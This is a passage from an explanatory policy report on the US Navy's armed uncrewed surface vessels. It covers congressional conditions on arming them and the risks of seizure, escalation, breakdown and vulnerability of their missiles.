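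Section 227 of the 2021 act contains the condition on weapons. AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227* (2021), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. It applies to both the large and the medium class:

- **Working components.** At least 30 days before using research money to buy a vessel, the Navy must send Congress an independent assessment of the technical risks. It must also certify that critical subsystems "have been demonstrated in vessel-representative form, fit, and function". These include engines, generators, navigation software, encryption and military payloads.
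- **Weapons.** The Navy "may not integrate any offensive weapon system into a covered vessel" until 30 days after the Secretary of Defense makes two certifications. One is that the vessel will obey the law, "including the law of armed conflict", and the secretary must explain in detail how it will do so. The other is that it is "the most appropriate surface vessel to meet applicable offensive military requirements".
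- **A study of alternatives.** Within a year, the Navy had to compare armed uncrewed vessels with other ships, including amphibious ships, container ships and bulk carriers. The study had to cover "offensive strike capability and capacity from the Mark–41 vertical launch system", the launch cells that destroyers use.

Under the first condition, the subsystems must meet the Pentagon's performance thresholds or "have maturation plans in place" to meet them later, so the Navy could satisfy this requirement with a plan.

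The weapons condition is also open to argument because section 227 defines neither "offensive" nor "integrate". An automatic gun that shoots down missiles is presumably defensive. Connecting a missile launcher in a shipping container to the ship's power and communications is more sensibly read as integrating it, but the Navy could argue that the launcher is cargo because a crane can remove it in port.

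Klare (2021), in *Navy Presses Ahead With Unmanned Vessels*, thought this condition reflected concern that no officers would be aboard to oversee an uncrewed ship in combat. But the text requires compliance with the law, not that anyone approve a launch. The Pentagon might try to show compliance with evidence about either its officers or its software.

Ranger fired its SM-6 missile about eight months after section 227 became law. The launch probably did not violate the section, which restricts the Secretary of the Navy, because the Strategic Capabilities Office did not transfer the Overlord ships to the Navy until early 2022.

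### The Navy's reply, and the small crews

The Congressional Research Service reported in 2021 that the Navy had changed its LUSV plans to comply with the new laws, leaving more time to develop the technology and work out how to use the ships before producing them in quantity. The Navy also studied other ways to carry the missiles while keeping the LUSV in its plans.

In March 2021 the Navy published its *Unmanned Campaign Framework*, partly to reassure lawmakers. In it, the Navy promised "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Klare noted that it did not explain how it would ensure this. Representative Elaine Luria, a retired Navy officer, complained that the framework had plenty of buzzwords and few details.

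A more practical answer came the next month, when the destroyer Michael Monsoor oversaw Sea Hunter and Seahawk in a simulated Pacific battle that included "targeting and fires". The exercise gave the destroyer's crew practice in working with the two ships, but neither of them fired missiles.

The Navy expected to put small crews on the LUSV at times, which could also have addressed some objections, because a crew could repair an engine, fight a fire or guard the missiles. In 2019, defense analysts Bryan Clark and Timothy Walton had proposed a similar ship, a small missile warship that would normally sail with a crew but could sail without one.

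As late as July 2025, the Navy's request for MASC designs still asked for room for eight people for up to 14 days, though only in its lowest category of desired features, according to the Congressional Research Service. A month later, Captain Matt Lewis, who ran the program, said that allowing for people aboard "creates a lot of other requirements and cost and complications". Captain Garrett Miller, who commanded the Navy's uncrewed ship squadrons, said, "We definitely want unmanned. Period." TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy’s Drone Ship* quotes both officers.

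In December 2025 Congress made this preference law for the first MASC vessels, in section 130 of the authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Congress had slowed the LUSV because its equipment was unproven, but the new law ruled out a crew that could have dealt with equipment failures. The change is defensible, because the Navy had five more years of experience by then and living quarters would have raised the price. Still, a crew would have been one of the easiest answers to several of the objections below.

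### Which conditions bind the vessels ordered in 2026?

| Provision | Main condition | Does it apply to the thirty new vessels? |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriators' agreement, fiscal year 2020 | No vertical launch system on the LUSVs bought that year | No |
| Section 1034, fiscal year 2020 | Tests of critical systems before the first procurement spending on a class | Yes, if the money comes from the Navy's shipbuilding or "other procurement" accounts |
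| Section 122, fiscal year 2021 | Limits on the medium and large programs | No, Congress repealed it in December 2025 |
| Section 227, fiscal year 2021 | Demonstrated subsystems, and legal certification before offensive weapons | Unclear |
| Section 122, fiscal year 2026 | A 720-hour test of engines and electrical systems without maintenance | Yes |
| Section 130, fiscal year 2026 | No support systems for people | Not by its wording, which names only the first MASC vessels |

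Whether section 227 is still in force matters most, because it is the only one of these provisions about weapons and the law of war. Its wording covers medium vessels, so it would apply to the thirty new ships if it still stands. But section 811 of the 2026 act amended or repealed 86 provisions of earlier defense acts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the repeal of the old section 122 but did not mention section 227. The Navy could settle the matter by saying whether it considers itself bound, and by publishing any certification before it puts missiles on the ships.

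Section 122 of the 2026 act, which is much clearer, requires contracts for medium or large vessels to include a demonstration in which the main engines and electrical systems run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance. The Navy cannot accept delivery until its secretary certifies that the test succeeded. Until then, the Navy can make financing payments of no more than 80 percent to most companies, or 90 percent to small businesses.

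Many lawmakers now want the Navy to move faster. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in April, one speaker called for "a real sense of urgency" and complained that some admirals were opposing innovation. Defense One (2026) reported that the House's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would require a strategy for integrating uncrewed surface vessels into the fleet, with a report to Congress within 210 days. According to Seapower's *HASC Marks National Defense Authorization Bill*, the House Armed Services Committee tried to exempt uncrewed vessels from the Senior Technical Authority in an earlier defense bill. As of June 2026, the law still did not exempt them.

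### Could someone steal the ship?

An uncrewed ship has no one aboard to resist a boarding party. In its article on crewless designs, TWZ called the protection of such vessels an open question, especially when they operate independently.

Even a crewed ship nearby may not prevent the seizure of an uncrewed vessel. In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel sent a small boat to take an unarmed underwater glider while the survey ship Bowditch was only about 500 yards away. Bowditch's crew protested by radio, but the Chinese ship left with the glider.

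Iran seized three American surface drones in 2022. All were Saildrone Explorers, unarmed craft 23 feet long that collect images and other data. On the night of 29 August, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship began towing one in the Persian Gulf. The American patrol ship Thunderbolt and a helicopter pursued the ship, and the Iranians released the drone after about four hours. Days later, an Iranian frigate lifted two more out of the Red Sea. Two American destroyers were in the area, and Iran returned the drones the next day, but the Navy said their cameras were missing.

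The United States recovered its property from both countries without firing a shot. But a captor could remove a missile's electronics in a few hours, and the missing cameras suggest that one would try. The Navy also had ships close by each time. If the nearest destroyer were 300 nautical miles away, it would need ten hours to arrive at 30 knots.

The best reply is that none of these craft resembled an armed medium vessel. A glider drifts slowly, and a few people can lift it from the water. A large ship that can make 25 knots and steers away from approaching boats is much harder to board, at least until someone damages its propellers. The Navy can design the ship without controls for an intruder to use, lock the launcher and have the software erase the encryption keys. It could also sink a captured ship, though that would be drastic in peacetime.

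A few guards aboard would make boarding harder, but they could also become captives. In January 2016 Iran held ten American sailors overnight after their two small patrol boats entered its waters. Losing a glider is much less serious. The theft of an armed uncrewed ship would fall between the two, because the captor would have American missiles but no hostages. These seizures are a good argument against sending armed ships out alone in peacetime, but a weaker one against arming ships that travel with a strike group.

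### Would it make fighting more likely?

A rival might attack an uncrewed ship more readily because nobody would die, and an American commander might send one somewhere too dangerous for sailors. The Congressional Research Service lists several writers who worry that large uncrewed vessels could lead to miscalculation or escalation, including David Axe in *Autonomous Navies Could Make War More Likely* (2020) and Jonathan Panter in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* (2023).

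In the best-known real case, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019. The drone had cost more than $100 million, over twice the price of one of the Navy's new medium vessels. President Trump prepared to strike Iran but called off the attack, saying he had learned it might kill 150 people, which would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Iran had been willing to shoot, but the lack of American casualties made it easier for the United States not to retaliate.

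The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran experimental wargames in which some teams of national security professionals lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. The teams that lost a drone generally responded with less force. The comparison is useful because the main difference between the scenarios was whether the aircraft had a crew. But the players faced no real consequences, and the games involved aircraft rather than missile-armed ships.

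In a RAND wargame published in 2020, both sides in an Asian crisis had many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers suggested that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. The game shows how such escalation could happen, but a single game cannot establish how often it would.

Rivals might attack uncrewed ships more often than crewed ones, but milder responses could offset the added risk of war. Suppose a rival attacks a crewed ship once in 20 years, and each attack has a 20 percent chance of starting a war. If the rival attacks uncrewed ships five times as often, but each attack has only a 4 percent chance of starting a war, the risk is the same, about 1 percent a year. Nobody has measured these rates for ships, so it is uncertain which effect would be larger.

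Missiles probably make the problem worse. A rival has little reason to rush to sink an unarmed surveillance ship, but in a crisis it may want to destroy an armed one before that ship can fire. An American commander who expects this may want to fire first to avoid losing the missiles.

However, an officer whose own crew is in danger has an even stronger reason to shoot early. The supervisor of an uncrewed ship can wait to learn the purpose of a suspicious boat that approaches, because the worst result is the loss of equipment. This is the best argument that removing the crew could make a crisis safer, but it holds only if the rules of engagement require the supervisor to wait.

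Rivals could also agree on how to behave around uncrewed ships. Thomas Shugart, a former submarine officer, proposed such confidence-building measures for the Indo-Pacific in 2024. An agreement might set safe distances or require warnings before anyone touches another country's vessel. But neither side could easily tell which of the other's ships were armed if missiles were hidden in ordinary containers.

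### What if it breaks down with missiles aboard?

Warships break down often, and their crews repair them at sea. On an uncrewed ship, a clogged fuel filter that a sailor could replace in twenty minutes might end the voyage.

During Sea Hunter's voyage to Hawaii and back, people from an escort vessel briefly boarded it to check the electrical and propulsion systems, according to Leidos, which built the ship. A ship operating alone in the western Pacific would have no escort crew to make such checks.

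Smaller boats have had worse incidents. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California, and that another had hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, a different drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. None of these boats were descended from Sea Hunter, but Saronic, which made one of the two that collided, is now building ten of the Navy's medium vessels.

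In April 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the Navy had not fully established criteria for judging its uncrewed prototypes. Without such criteria, the Navy would have difficulty telling when a prototype is reliable enough to carry missiles. The office also found that the Navy's plans left out part of the cost of developing and operating the prototypes.

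In its July 2025 request for designs, the Navy put reliability in its second tier of desired features and building a vessel in less than 18 months in the first. The 720-hour test that Congress imposed that December partly corrects this, but an unreliable ship could still pass. A ship whose machinery fails at random about once every 1,000 hours has a 49 percent chance of getting through 720 hours without a failure, but only a 19 percent chance of getting through a 70-day mission like the one DARPA imagined for Sea Hunter. Thirty such ships would have about 22 failures in a month at sea.

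The test also covers only engines and electrical systems, not the steering software or the launcher, and companies can do it on land.

Gassler and Trinque replied for the Navy, telling senators that the technology has matured enough to make more prototypes unnecessary. The companies that won the September order had also passed tests at sea. These are reasonable grounds for buying the ships, but the Navy has not published enough about the test results to show how long a ship can operate without help.

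A breakdown also need not endanger anyone. If the engine stops, the missiles stay in their cells, and a crash in the steering software should not cause a launcher with its own locks to fire. Fire and drifting are more realistic dangers. Nobody is aboard to fight a fire, and a disabled ship drifting at 2 knots would travel 48 nautical miles in a day, perhaps into waters where another country could seize it. The Navy could reduce both risks by keeping missiles off each new design until a ship of that design has completed several long voyages without repairs.

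### Would the missiles survive long enough to use?

An uncrewed ship is useful as an adjunct magazine only if it survives until the fleet needs its missiles. A medium vessel has no crew to control damage, and the Navy has not announced any defensive weapons for the new ones. A destroyer could shoot down missiles aimed at the uncrewed ship, but it would use up its own missiles or have to stay nearby.

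Whether missiles are safer on medium uncrewed vessels or on a destroyer depends partly on how many shots an enemy needs to sink each. Suppose two missiles are enough to sink a medium vessel carrying four. Destroying 96 American missiles spread across 24 such vessels would then take 48 enemy missiles. The missiles are safer on a destroyer carrying all 96 if it can stop enough attacks that sinking it takes 60 missiles, but safer on the smaller vessels if sinking it takes only 30. The enemy also has to find 24 ships instead of one, which favors the smaller vessels, but it might sink some of them with cheap drones instead of missiles.

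The Navy is prepared to lose some uncrewed ships, but their missiles are expensive and slow to replace. A commander willing to risk an unarmed ship might hold back one carrying missiles, which would defeat much of the purpose of removing the crew.

One answer is to give the ships better defenses. The MASC request called for at least 75 kilowatts of power for each large container, which TWZ noted could be relevant to laser or microwave weapons. But a ship with its own defenses, sensors and more powerful generators would cost more and start to resemble the crewed warship it was supposed to supplement.

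Another answer is to mix armed ships with unarmed decoys. If ten of the thirty new vessels carried four missiles each and the rest carried empty containers, an enemy who could not tell them apart would destroy an average of 1.3 missiles for each ship it sank. The Navy would, however, have 40 missiles at sea on these vessels instead of 120.

Naval officers and analysts disagree about arming uncrewed ships. Vice Admiral James Kilby favored the LUSV as a missile ship. Melissa Kirkendall, then the acting head of the Navy office responsible for uncrewed ships, said in July 2025 that MASC would enable "distributed lethality", which means spreading offensive weapons across many vessels. R. Robinson Harris, a retired Navy captain, and several colleagues also wanted missiles on inexpensive ships, but their January 2019 proposal was to convert merchant ships and keep small crews aboard.

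RAND's 2013 study gives more support to using uncrewed surface vessels as sensors and decoys. RAND rated observing an adversary, deception and electronic warfare among the jobs highly suitable for them. In its budget papers for fiscal year 2026, the Navy gave the first MASC vessels similar work, including making it harder for an enemy to find targets. A ship doing these jobs can be useful even if the enemy sinks it, because the attack uses up weapons and may reveal where they came from.

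Gassler and Trinque took a position between the two, in which uncrewed scouts, some of them armed, would support a crewed battle force. The Navy could, for example, send unarmed ships ahead and keep the ones with missiles near a destroyer. The missiles would be better protected there, but the Navy could not fire them from places too dangerous for a crew.
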